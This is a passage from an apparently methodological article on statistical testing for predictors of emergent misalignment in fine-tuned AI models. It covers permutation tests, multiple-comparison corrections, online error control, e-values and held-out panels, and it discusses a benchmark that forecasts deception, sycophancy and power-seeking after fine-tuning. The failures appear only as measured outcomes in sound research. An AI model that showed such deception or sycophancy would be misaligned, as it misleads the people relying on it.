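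Any selection step that a computer can repeat can also go inside the loop. If the researcher always uses the layer with the strongest correlation, the program should choose the best layer again after every shuffle. For the earlier "risk index" of ten useless properties, choosing the signs again in every shuffle lowers the false-positive rate from about 70% to 5%. Repeating the selection doesn't work for a predictor that someone invented after reading the datasets of the models that didn't fit, because nobody can repeat the invention thousands of times. Lists that grow this way need the methods in the next section.

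The test needs no new training runs or model answers, only a table with twelve rows, a few lines of code and a few seconds. The one technical requirement is a measure that is comparable across predictors. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, recommend statistics such as the correlation coefficient rather than raw regression slopes. A slope depends on a predictor's units, so the predictor with the largest slopes could determine the strongest result in every shuffle.

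### Shuffling related models

A permutation test assumes that the outcomes are *exchangeable*, meaning that under the null hypothesis any rearrangement of them is as probable as the real one. This is roughly true for twelve copies of one base model fine-tuned on unrelated datasets, but not for twelve models from four families. If the three Llama models have similar misalignment rates because of their shared ancestry, shuffling spreads those rates across families and produces panels that would rarely occur in reality.

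The test then gives p-values that are too small. The last section's panel has four families of three models, equivalent to about six independent models. On that panel, a useless predictor that has the same value throughout each family would pass the usual threshold for twelve models roughly 23% of the time instead of 5%.

Winkler and colleagues describe two restricted ways to shuffle grouped data. The researcher can move whole families, as in the last section, or shuffle the rates only within each family, which allows 1,296 orderings for four families of three. Within-family shuffling tests whether the predictor explains differences between models in the same family, so it can't be used for a predictor that doesn't vary within families.

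Biologists face the same difficulty when they compare related species. *Phylogeny-corrected identification of microbial gene families relevant to human gut colonization* reports high false-positive rates in tests that treat related bacteria as independent, and corrects them with a statistical model of the family tree. Another solution, called *permulation*, combines permutation and simulation. *Pan-mammalian analysis of molecular constraints underlying extended lifespan* simulates a random trait evolving along the mammalian family tree, then gives the highest real value to the species with the highest simulated value, the second highest to the next, and so on. This shuffles the real values while keeping close relatives similar.

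Alignment researchers could try the same with family trees of AI models, such as those Yax and colleagues built. They would have to assume that misalignment drifts along the tree like a biological trait. This assumption is doubtful for models that share training data or learned from another model's outputs, because those connections run between separate branches.

### Which tests belong to one family

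All these methods correct for a defined set of tests, which statisticians call a family (unrelated to model families). The researcher has to decide which tests the family contains, and that decision can change the result.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In one experiment, they moved an instruction about the answer's format from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this raised the rate of giving in by 19.0 percentage points for one small Qwen model and lowered it by 7.8 points for another. The difference between the two changes had a p-value of 0.0059.

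They applied Holm's method to three different families:

| Family | Tests | Limit for this result | Passes at p = 0.0059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| All comparisons in the instruction experiment | 13 | 0.0042 | No |
| Nearly all comparisons in the paper | 41 | 0.0021 | No |

They adopted the smallest family because, they argue, the largest counts a repeat of an earlier test as a new hypothesis and gives control experiments the same weight as the main claims. This is reasonable, since under the largest family, adding more checks would weaken the evidence for the original result. The smallest family leaves out one of their five main comparisons about the timing of objections, which was not significant. Including it would lower the limit to 0.0125, and the result would still pass.

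But there are plausible reasons for many groupings, and a researcher who picks one after seeing the p-values adds another forking path. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing all three, so readers can see that the result depends on the choice.

For a search on a panel, a workable rule is to include in the family every test that the researcher would have reported as a discovery if it had succeeded. If any of the twenty predictors could have become the main finding, all twenty belong in the family, along with every alternative misalignment rate that the researcher tried. A check that the judge model agrees with human raters does not belong, because no result of that check would have counted as a new predictor. The family still includes all twenty predictors if the researcher splits the search into four papers with five predictors each.

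### The case against correction

Some scientists reject corrections altogether. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman with the clearest objection. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, Rothman (1990) argues that reducing false positives increases the number of real effects that researchers miss. He also argues that correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe, whereas science rests on the assumption that nature follows regular laws. He adds that scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

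Andrew Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate whether or not every null hypothesis is true. False positives also remain a problem when some predictors are real. If two of twenty independent predictors are real, the other eighteen still have a 60% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Rothman's point about missed effects is serious for small panels. Suppose many projects each test twenty predictors on twelve models, and exactly one of the twenty is real, with a true correlation of 0.5. Without correction, only about 30% of the significant results are real, much as in the earlier pessimistic calculation. Bonferroni correction raises this to about 60%, but nearly nine projects in ten then find no significant predictors.

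But if half of the twenty predictors are real, as in the optimistic calculation, most uncorrected findings are true, and Bonferroni would discard more than four in five of the true ones. Rothman's policy therefore works well when most candidates are real and following up a false lead takes little work. On a panel of AI models, following up a false lead takes several training runs, and nobody knows what share of candidates are real. A researcher can reasonably use uncorrected results to choose what to test next, but they are poor evidence that a predictor works.

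Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that effects in social science are almost never exactly zero, so researchers should worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size wrong. They fit a *multilevel model* instead of demanding stronger evidence for each estimate. The model treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and moves every estimate towards the overall average. This shrinkage is strongest for the least precise estimates.

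They tested the method with simulated data on coaching programmes in eight schools, where the programmes' true effects differed only slightly. Ordinary comparisons between pairs of schools produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. The multilevel model produced at least one significant difference in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences were in the right direction.

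The same calculation is possible for correlations. Convert each correlation to z, as for the confidence intervals in the last section, and suppose that the true values are centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The shrunken estimate is

z × τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error, about 1/3 for twelve models. The surprise score's correlation of 0.60 has a z of 0.69. If τ is 0.2, so that about two thirds of the true correlations lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the formula multiplies this by 0.26. The estimate falls to a correlation of about 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.48. This is arguably more useful than a statement that the predictor failed a correction, since it also deals with the exaggeration of winning correlations.

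τ is hard to estimate. On a panel of twelve models, the z values of twenty unrelated predictors will have a standard deviation of about 0.33 if all the predictors are useless, and about 0.39 if τ is 0.2. Chance alone changes a standard deviation calculated from twenty values by around 0.05, so a researcher can barely distinguish the two cases. The amount of shrinkage then depends largely on the researcher's prior assumptions about how good the candidates are.

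The method also assumes that the researcher has no reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. Gelman and colleagues say this assumption was natural in their examples because all the estimates concerned the same phenomenon, but that unrelated outcomes require more elaborate models. A list containing training loss, answer length and a distance between activations is closer to the case of unrelated outcomes. Versions of one predictor from 48 layers fit the assumption better, as do estimates of one predictor's effect in several model families.

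They make an exception that may fit the search for predictors best. It concerns a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which came from one of about twenty possible comparisons. Real differences in sex ratios are tiny, so the null hypothesis was approximately true, and they accept that a Bonferroni correction "may not be such a bad idea" there. The same reasoning applies if most candidate predictors of misalignment are close to useless. Gelman later joked, in *In one of life's horrible ironies*, that after writing a paper with that title he now spends much of his time worrying about multiple comparisons.

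## Correction when predictors or training runs are added one at a time

The corrections in the last section need a complete list of predictors before the first test. In practice, researchers often add predictors after seeing earlier results, which produces a *growing list*. Alternatively, they may keep the same predictor and train more models. People call both habits "sequential testing", but they cause different problems. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, use "online" for a stream of new hypotheses and "sequential" for one hypothesis tested on accumulating data.

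### Alpha-spending

Alpha is the usual name for a significance threshold, written a in the formulas here. *Alpha-spending* treats the permitted 5% error rate as a budget. Every test uses up some of it, and the thresholds of all the tests, however many there turn out to be, must add up to no more than 0.05. One suitable schedule gives test number t the threshold

a_t = 0.05 × 6/(π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these thresholds add up to exactly 0.05 even if the search never ends. The table applies the schedule to a panel of twelve models.

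| Test | Threshold | Correlation needed | Power if the true correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.62 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 0.73 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.82 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.86 | 1% |

Alpha-spending keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, no matter how the predictors are related. The surprise score, with a p-value of 0.04, would fail even if it were tested first. If it were tested seventh, it would need a p-value of about 0.0006 or lower to pass.

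The schedule favours researchers who test their best ideas first. Researchers who can commit to a maximum number of tests do better to divide the budget equally, as Robertson and colleagues suggest. This is the Bonferroni correction, applied when some of the predictors have yet to be chosen. With a maximum of five tests, each predictor gets a threshold of 0.01 and 17% power, so the fifth has about four times the power it would have under the schedule.

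### Alpha-investing, LORD and SAFFRON

Under alpha-spending, the budget can only shrink. In 2008, Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed *alpha-investing*, in which discoveries increase the budget for later tests. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes a version in which the researcher typically starts with a budget of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A failed test at threshold *a* reduces the budget by *a*/(1 − *a*), and a discovery adds at most 0.05.

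Suppose the first predictor fails at a threshold of 0.02 and the second at 0.01. These tests reduce the budget by 0.0204 and 0.0101, leaving 0.0170. If the third predictor passes, the budget rises to 0.0670. The researcher could then test the fourth at a threshold as high as 0.063, which is more lenient than an ordinary uncorrected test.

Alpha-investing gives this reward because it controls the share of discoveries that are false, rather than the chance of making any error. With more discoveries, the same share allows more false ones. The exact quantity it controls is the *marginal false discovery rate*, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the sum of the expected number of all discoveries and a small constant, usually 0.95.

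The share of false discoveries pooled across projects can differ greatly from the ordinary false discovery rate, which averages each project's share. If half of all projects make one discovery, which is false, and the other half make nineteen, all real, then 5% of the pooled discoveries are false, but the average share per project is 50%. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) points out that alpha-investing has no general guarantee of controlling the ordinary rate. But if every predictor is useless, alpha-investing with its usual settings keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%.

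LORD ("levels based on recent discovery") has a stronger guarantee. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proves that rules of this type control the ordinary false discovery rate if the p-values are independent. LORD starts with part of the 5% and spreads it over future tests, with later tests getting less. Each discovery adds more, which LORD spreads over the following tests in the same way.

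For example, with a starting budget of 0.025 and the proportions from the schedule above, the first threshold is 0.015 and the fifth is 0.0006. Without a discovery, the sixth would be 0.0004. If the fifth predictor is the first to pass, the improved version, LORD++, adds 0.025 to the budget and assigns 61% of that to the next test, which raises the sixth threshold to 0.0156. Later discoveries add 0.05 each.

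SAFFRON deducts from the budget only when a test's p-value exceeds 0.5, so a predictor that misses significance with a lower p-value uses none of it. A useless predictor has a 50% chance of a p-value above 0.5, and a real one seldom has one that high, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 roughly estimates how many useless predictors the researcher has tested. To offset the skipped deductions, SAFFRON starts with half the budget and adds back half as much for each discovery.

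| Method | Cost of a failed test | Earned by a discovery | Error rate controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | a | Nothing | Family-wise |
| Alpha-investing | a/(1 − a) | Up to 0.05 | Marginal false discovery rate |
| LORD++ | a | 0.05 minus the starting budget, then 0.05 each time | False discovery rate, if p-values are independent |
| SAFFRON, cutoff 0.5 | a if p is above 0.5, otherwise nothing | Half as much as LORD++ | False discovery rate, if p-values are independent |

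### Performance with few tests

These methods work best when there are many discoveries, because each one adds to the error budget for later tests. Robertson and colleagues see the largest gains in streams of more than a thousand tests, such as website experiments at technology companies, but a search for predictors of misalignment might involve ten or twenty tests.

The closest evidence comes from platform trials in medicine, which compare a series of treatments with a shared control group and add new treatments along the way. In *Online error control for platform trials*, Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2022) simulated trials of 5 to 20 treatments with a nominal error rate of 2.5% per test. With 20 ineffective treatments and no correction, the chance of at least one false positive reached about 40%.

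When only one treatment worked, LORD and SAFFRON were generally much less likely than Bonferroni to detect it. When nearly half of the treatments worked and they came in random order, SAFFRON had more power than Bonferroni in trials of ten or more treatments, and LORD had more power than Bonferroni in trials of fifteen or more. Bonferroni also lost more power than SAFFRON when the planners overestimated how many treatments they would test.

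Correction methods can give very different results on the same data. STAMPEDE, a platform trial for prostate cancer, produced seven p-values in this order: 0.450, 0.006, 0.022, 0.847, 0.130, 0.001 and 0.266. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* applies several methods to them, assuming a maximum of twenty treatments. Three treatments count as effective without correction, two under SAFFRON, one when the budget is divided equally, and none under LORD++. The threshold for the eighth treatment would be 0.0165 under SAFFRON and 0.0002 under LORD++.

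Alpha-spending with a stated maximum is therefore the better choice for a search that may contain one real predictor or none. Its guarantee also holds under weaker assumptions about the data.

### The condition behind the guarantees

Every method in the table assumes that the p-values are valid. For alpha-spending, a useless predictor must have at most a probability a_t of passing test t. The methods that earn budget back need this to hold even after taking the earlier results into account:

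P(p_t ≤ a_t | earlier results) ≤ a_t, if predictor t is useless.

*SAFFRON* (2018) calls p-values that meet this requirement *conditionally super-uniform*. The requirement is enough for LORD++ and SAFFRON to control the marginal false discovery rate, but their guarantee for the ordinary false discovery rate also requires the p-values to be independent.

Related predictors can break the condition even if the researcher chose them all in advance. Their false positives tend to occur together, so alpha-investing would add budget after the first false discovery, just before testing a predictor that is likely to be a false positive too. Alpha-spending still works, because each predictor taken by itself has the right chance of passing.

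Every method in the table loses its guarantee if the researcher designs a predictor after looking at the outcomes. Suppose the researcher in the running example follows the alpha-spending schedule exactly. They test the surprise score first, and it fails, with a p-value of 0.04 against a threshold of 0.030. They then test the revised score from earlier, which they adjusted for disclaimers after seeing which models didn't fit the pattern. It passes, with a p-value of 0.002 against a threshold of 0.0076.

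The threshold of 0.0076 is calculated correctly, but it is no longer the chance of a false positive. Suppose the datasets differ in fifty noticeable, independent ways, none of which affects misalignment. If the researcher reads the datasets already knowing the misalignment rates and tests only the difference that fits best, the chance that it passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0076)^50, or about 32%. The schedule corrects for only one test because the researcher calculated only one p-value, even though they chose that difference by mentally comparing all fifty with the misalignment rates.

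Methods for dependent p-values don't correct for selecting the best-fitting difference from many. Javanmard and Montanari list reused data and hypotheses chosen in response to earlier outcomes as sources of dependence, and they offer a stricter version of LORD for dependent tests. But their proof assumes that each useless predictor's p-value, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The p-value of the best-fitting difference out of fifty violates this assumption, because it is usually close to 0 even when all fifty are useless.

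*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes alpha-investing for people who explore a dataset interactively. The method suits them because it doesn't require the total number of tests in advance and never reverses an earlier decision. But here too, the guarantee doesn't hold if the analyst has studied the graphs before choosing the next hypothesis.

The researcher's knowledge of the earlier results therefore matters. In an example from Robertson and colleagues, the researcher can even validly test the same p-value twice. Suppose a predictor fails at a threshold of 0.01 and the researcher learns only that it failed. If the predictor is useless, its p-value is now equally likely to be anywhere between 0.01 and 1, so its chance of passing a second test at 0.02 is about 1%, well below the 2% that the threshold allows. A researcher who knew that the p-value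 was 0.015 could choose a threshold that made it pass. Alpha-spending can likewise remain valid on a reused panel if someone else holds the outcomes and answers only "pass" or "fail". The next section covers this arrangement.

### Fresh runs for each test

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to test each new predictor on new models. The researcher can then study the old panel as closely as they like, because doing so doesn't make a useless predictor any more likely to match the rates in models that haven't been trained yet. Testing five predictors, each on a new panel of twelve models, would take sixty training runs.

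The new runs must also differ from the old ones in whatever the claim is about. A claim about datasets, for example, must be tested on new datasets, because a predictor fitted to the quirks of twelve datasets would probably pass again on models trained on the same twelve with new seeds.

Aharoni and Rosset describe a scheme for public databases in which researchers contribute new data for each test they run, so the database grows fast enough to keep later tests powerful despite their stricter thresholds. Several alignment groups could maintain a shared panel of models in the same way. Javanmard and Montanari note that the old and new data must be of the same quality and come from the same distribution. Groups with different base models, judges or training recipes would struggle to meet this requirement. Adding data also doesn't remove the bias from a predictor that somebody designed while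 looking at the older outcomes.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

The other kind of sequential testing tests the same hypothesis again as data are added. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether adding disclaimers to a dataset of bad advice makes models trained on it less misaligned. They train one model on the original dataset and one on a version with disclaimers, using the same seed. They repeat this with further seeds and record which model in each pair is less misaligned. If disclaimers make no difference, each pair is like a coin toss. The pair is the right unit because the claim concerns these two versions of the dataset and this base model.

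A *sign test* counts the wins for the disclaimer version and calculates the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well. Five wins out of five give a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. If the researcher plans twenty pairs and tests once at the end, they need 15 wins for significance, and the chance of a false positive is about 2%. If they test after every pair and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, the chance of a false positive within twenty pairs is 9.9%.

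Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. The error comes from having many chances to cross the significance threshold. A lucky streak that would have faded by the twentieth pair can end the experiment at the fifth or eighth.

The sign test limits how much repeated checking raises the false-positive rate, because its p-value moves in large steps. A test that uses the size of each difference gives the researcher more chances of a false positive. If the variation between seeds is known, checking the result of such a test after every pair raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 14% by the fifth check, 19% by the tenth and 25% by the twentieth. Without a limit on the number of seeds, a significant result is certain to appear eventually.

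### E-values

An *e-value* lets the researcher stop at any time. It is the payoff from a bet of one unit of money against the null hypothesis. The bet can't lose more than the stake, and its expected payoff is at most one if the null hypothesis is true, so a large payoff is evidence against the null hypothesis. For a threshold a, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the payoff reaches 1/a, which is 20 when a is 0.05.

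The limit of 20 works because nobody can profit on average from fair bets. If a gambler who starts with one unit could reach 20 units more than 5% of the time, stopping there would give an expected payoff above 20 × 0.05, or one unit, so the bets would not be fair. The argument doesn't depend on when the researcher checks or why they stop. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) uses the term *e-process* for a running payoff whose expected value, when the bets are fair, is at most one unit at every possible stopping time.

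Suppose the researcher in the disclaimer experiment bets 60% of their current money on the disclaimer version before training each pair. A win multiplies the money by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4. If disclaimers make no difference, the average multiplier is 1. The invented results below include one loss, in the third pair.

| Pairs so far | Latest result | E-value | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
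| 1 | Win | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Win | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Loss | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Win | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| 5 | Win | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| 6 | Win | 4.2 | 0.11 |
| 7 | Win | 6.7 | 0.063 |
| 8 | Win | 10.7 | 0.035 |
| 9 | Win | 17.2 | 0.020 |
| 10 | Win | 27.5 | 0.011 |

A researcher watching the p-value would have stopped after eight pairs, with an inflated risk of a false positive. The e-value passes 20 after ten pairs, and the researcher can stop there without inflating that risk. If it had reached only 15, they could have trained more pairs and tested again, also without inflating the risk.

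The same bet can test a predictor. The researcher prepares new datasets in pairs, one with a high surprise score and one with a low score, and bets that the high-scoring one will produce the more misaligned model. In both cases, the researcher must place each bet before seeing that pair's outcome. The stake can depend on all the earlier pairs, because the next pair is still a fair coin toss if the null hypothesis is true.

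### The cost in power

Being free to stop at any time makes the evidence look weaker. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so the ten pairs in the table give a p-value of 1/27.5, or 0.036. A researcher who had planned exactly ten pairs could have reported a p-value of 0.011 for the same results.

Suppose the disclaimer version really wins 80% of the time. A planned sign test on 16 pairs has about 80% power to detect this. The e-value has 65% power if the researcher stops after at most 16 pairs, and needs a maximum of about 22 pairs to reach 79%. With that maximum, the average experiment takes about 14 pairs, because many experiments stop early.

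Each pair takes two training runs, so a project with twenty runs can form at most ten pairs. With ten pairs, the e-value has about 40% power, while a planned test on eight pairs would have about 50%. The e-value is more attractive when the researcher may be able to add more runs later.

The result also depends on the stake. Staking 60% of the money is ideal if the true win rate is 80%. If the true rate is 60%, the effect is still real, but a 60% stake tends to shrink the money because the losses outweigh the more frequent wins. A 20% stake would make it grow slowly.

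### E-values for a growing list

A project may add both predictors and runs. Xu and Ramdas's method for this, e-LOND, gives each predictor an e-value and controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between them. The threshold for test t is

a_t = 0.05 × g_t × (earlier discoveries + 1),

where g_1, g_2 and so on are fixed shares that add up to at most 1. With the shares Xu and Ramdas used in their simulations, 1/(t(t + 1)), the first predictor needs an e-value of 40, the fifth 600 and the tenth 2,200, if there have been no discoveries. With the 60% stake, an e-value of 600 takes fourteen wins in a row. One earlier discovery halves the requirement to 300.

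Making no assumptions about dependence allows several predictors to share data, but it doesn't cover predictors designed to fit those data. Xu and Ramdas say that they do not assume adaptively chosen hypotheses, and they treat that problem as part of a separate literature, which includes the work by Dwork and colleagues.

In *e-GAI*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of the lost power. Each test uses a share of what remains of the 5%, and the researcher can adjust that share as the search proceeds. Earlier discoveries raise later thresholds, as in e-LOND, but they never add to the 5%. To gain the extra power, the method requires each useless predictor's e-value to have an expected value of at most one even given the earlier decisions, which is the e-value version of the condition above.

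In simulations with 500 related tests, the two e-GAI methods, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, had much higher power than e-LOND. The original SAFFRON greatly exceeded its permitted false discovery rate on the same kind of data. On records of New York taxi use, e-LORD made 47 discoveries and e-LOND made 33.

Yao, Sun and Gang (2025), in *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference*, also let a researcher with several unfinished experiments decide at any point whether to declare a result, collect more data or drop an experiment. Dropping an experiment doesn't count as an error. A discovery in one experiment immediately frees budget for the others still running. The method could suit a laboratory that adds runs to several comparisons at once.

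*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) is partly motivated by AI agents that propose a hypothesis, analyse data and then propose another. One of its improvements to e-LOND carries unneeded evidence from earlier tests over to the current one. On a version of the taxi data, this raised the number of discoveries within known unusual periods from 8 to 16.

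A small project would gain much less. Without any discoveries, donations can lower the required e-value by at most 5%. For example, if the first predictor ends with an e-value of 0.9, the second needs an e-value of about 117 instead of 120.

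## Held-out panels

A held-out panel is a set of models or training runs used to test a predictor that was chosen without using their outcomes. The researcher can train new models after the search (see the previous section) or set some existing models aside at the start and keep their outcomes hidden. Either way, the researcher can explore the other models freely.

### What to hold out

The new part of the test should be whatever the claim is about.

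| New in the test | Claim that a success supports | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The finding holds for other questions put to the same models | Other training runs |
| Seeds | It doesn't depend on the luck of one training run | Other datasets |
| Datasets | It holds for other training data on the same base model | Other base models |
| Models | It holds for other models from the same families | Other families |
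| Model families | It holds for models with a different ancestry | Other tasks and other ways to measure the behaviour |

The surprise score is meant to predict a dataset's effect on a model, so the held-out runs in the running example need new datasets. If three datasets are rewritten versions of the same medical advice, they belong on the same side of the split. The circuit study by Haseeb and Tahir held out prompts but no models, so its final test supports a claim about only the three models it tested.

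In cross-validation, the researcher leaves out one model, fits the predictor to the rest, checks the forecast for the missing model, and repeats this for every model. This is a reasonable way to estimate the accuracy of a single method fixed in advance. But a researcher who compares twenty predictors by their cross-validated scores and keeps the best one has used all twelve outcomes to choose it, so no held-out models remain to test it.

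In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) describe an analyst who tests many useless attributes, then combines them into one strong but false predictor, much like the earlier "risk index". They point out that this can happen even if the analyst tests each hypothesis on a different random subset of the data. Dwork and colleagues likewise note that cross-validation would not have prevented the false 63% accuracy in their experiment with random attributes.

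### The search for generalization measures

Machine-learning researchers have conducted a large search across trained networks for predictors of the *generalization gap*, the difference between a network's error rate on new data and on its training data. The candidates were *generalization measures*, numbers calculated from the trained network and its training data that should be higher when the gap is larger.

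Most papers that proposed such a measure had tested it on only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) therefore trained more than 10,000 networks on two sets of images and compared over 40 measures. They varied seven training settings, including the learning rate and the number of layers.

They scored each measure from −1 to 1 by how often it put pairs of networks in the right order. A high score could be misleading. For example, a hypothetical measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly but guesses at random between networks of equal depth would score 0.362 over all pairs, because depth affects the gap. Its score fell to 0.11 when they compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged over the seven settings.

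Many measures based on the size of a network's weights did badly, and some predicted the reverse of what happened. Measures of *sharpness*, which is how quickly the error rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) retested 24 measures on thousands of new training runs. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, and trained ten networks with each setting. For each pair, they calculated how often a measure wrongly predicted which network would have the larger gap. They scored each measure by its error rate on its worst pair of settings, a stricter standard than the average it replaced.

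None of the 24 measures did better than a coin flip by this standard, and each was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but the effects of changing depth and width were much harder to predict. This was partly due to noise, since only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a large enough difference in the gap to use.

Judging measures by their worst case is harsh, and several worked for most pairs of settings. But the averages also differed in part from those in the earlier study. For changes in depth on one of the two image sets, Jiang and colleagues had found measures that worked well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none with an average much better than chance. The two groups had trained different kinds of networks. Most of the earlier networks used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training,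 and the later ones did not. Conclusions from a panel of twelve networks can change in this way too, since even these studies used thousands.

### A competition with hidden tasks

In 2020, several of the same researchers organised a public competition to predict the gap. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe how they divided the trained networks into eight tasks, each with its own combination of architecture and image set:

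- Competitors could download tasks 1 and 2 and study them freely.
- Tasks 4 and 5 stayed on the organisers' server (there was no task 3). Competitors submitted code and saw their scores on a leaderboard.
- Tasks 6 to 9 remained hidden until the end. Each team could submit one final program, and only its score on these tasks counted.

The leaderboard phase lasted twelve weeks and allowed up to five submissions a day, so a team could have checked its score on tasks 4 and 5 more than 400 times. A high score on those tasks could easily have come from repeated adjustment. The single final submission prevented this on tasks 6 to 9.

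The hidden tasks mainly tested whether a measure would work on new images. Three of the four used image sets that had not appeared in the earlier tasks, but all four used slightly changed versions of network designs that competitors had already seen. All eight tasks involved classifying images.

*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) reviews the leading methods. The winning team's best method combined a measure of how clearly a network's internal activations separated the classes with a measure of how accurately the network classified blends of training images. The runners-up also measured how well networks performed on altered training images. These methods succeeded on tasks that their inventors had never seen, which is better evidence than any of the earlier correlations.

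The organisers then released all 550 networks, and other groups used them to develop new measures. One group created a test set with an image generator, and accuracy on those images predicted the gap very well. Mouton and colleagues note that this method is useful in practice but doesn't connect the gap to any property of the network.

Their own measure is how far an image must change before the network classifies it differently, counting only changes in the directions in which the training images vary most. They developed it on the first four tasks and did no tuning on tasks 6 to 9, where it was highly competitive. Since the release, those tasks stay hidden only if researchers choose not to look at them. Published results also show which kinds of measure do well on them, so even a researcher who never opens the files may choose an idea because it suits those networks.

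### Alignment Forecasting

The benchmark paper *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) applied a similar design to misalignment. It tested whether someone could predict the effect of fine-tuning from the dataset and the original model, before any training.

They used 17 models, 32 datasets of about 1,000 examples each, and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Ten datasets each demonstrated one failure in one subject, such as business advice that flatters the user. Six contained correct answers to factual questions. The other sixteen came from two ordinary collections of training data, and most had bad examples mixed in, making up 10% to 50% of each dataset.

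The outcome came from multiple-choice tests. Each failure mode had 200 questions, each with four options, one of them misaligned, and each model answered every question 20 times. A failure counted as emerging if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning usually produced in that model.

For the final test, Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine datasets, so every test case combined a new model with a new dataset. They had trained 27 of the 45 possible combinations. They counted each measurable failure mode in each combination as a separate case, which gave 426 cases. The failure emerged in 22% of them.

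Their forecaster works in two stages. First, an AI agent reads the dataset and reports any harmful patterns, and a second model uses the report to score how coherently the data push towards each failure. A simple formula, fitted to the twelve weaker models and twenty other datasets, then combines four numbers:

- the score for the failure in question
- the dataset's highest score for any failure
- how often this failure emerged in the earlier runs
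- how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

The main measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher forecast to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The forecaster scored 0.80, while leading AI models that received the same kind of information in a prompt scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Showing those models how weaker models had behaved after training on the same dataset raised their scores to between 0.72 and 0.76. Giving one of them the four numbers raised its score to 0.79, though its probabilities were less accurate than the formula's.

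The study also shows that holding out only datasets can favor the wrong method. On Chen and colleagues' separate validation set, which paired new datasets with familiar models, flexible machine-learning methods scored up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the simple formula. When both the datasets and the models were new, the flexible methods scored 0.74 to 0.77 and the formula about 0.79. The researchers had avoided the wrong choice by leaving out one training model at a time and picking the method that performed best on the omitted models. They made all these decisions before using the test set.

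### How far the forecasting result goes

The 426 cases are not independent, because they come from five models and nine datasets, and six of the datasets are versions of one collection, UltraChat. The published standard error treats the cases as independent and gives a range of 0.77 to 0.83. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 200 random divisions of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. All of these values are well above 0.5, but this wider range gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

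All five test models were new, but four have relatives from the same developer among the twelve weaker models in the training set (for example, GPT-4.1 mini is a relative of GPT-4.1). The exception is DeepSeek-V3.1. The result is therefore better evidence for forecasts about a stronger model from a familiar family than for forecasts about a new family.

The comparison with prompted models makes the benefit of reading the data look larger than it is. A forecaster that uses only the last two numbers on the list, without reading the dataset, scores 0.74. Part of that score comes from knowing that some failures are more common than others, which doesn't help in choosing between datasets. For a single failure mode, the AUROC is 0.70 without reading the data and 0.79 with it.

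Three of the four numbers are also the same for every model. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. It does little to explain why a dataset corrupts one model but not another.

The multiple-choice outcome is another limit, because choosing a bad answer from a list differs from giving one in conversation. The researchers tested the difference indirectly by using their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat before fine-tuning. On the multiple-choice tests, training then added less misalignment to all four models they tried, but for GPT-4.1, removing the same number of random examples worked better.

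They then examined GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model talks to the target and another rates the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the rating for concerning behaviour by 0.09 points with filtering and 0.13 without, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. This experiment tests the filter more than the forecasts, and nobody has yet scored the forecasts against behaviour in open conversation.

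### Optimised and held-out benchmarks

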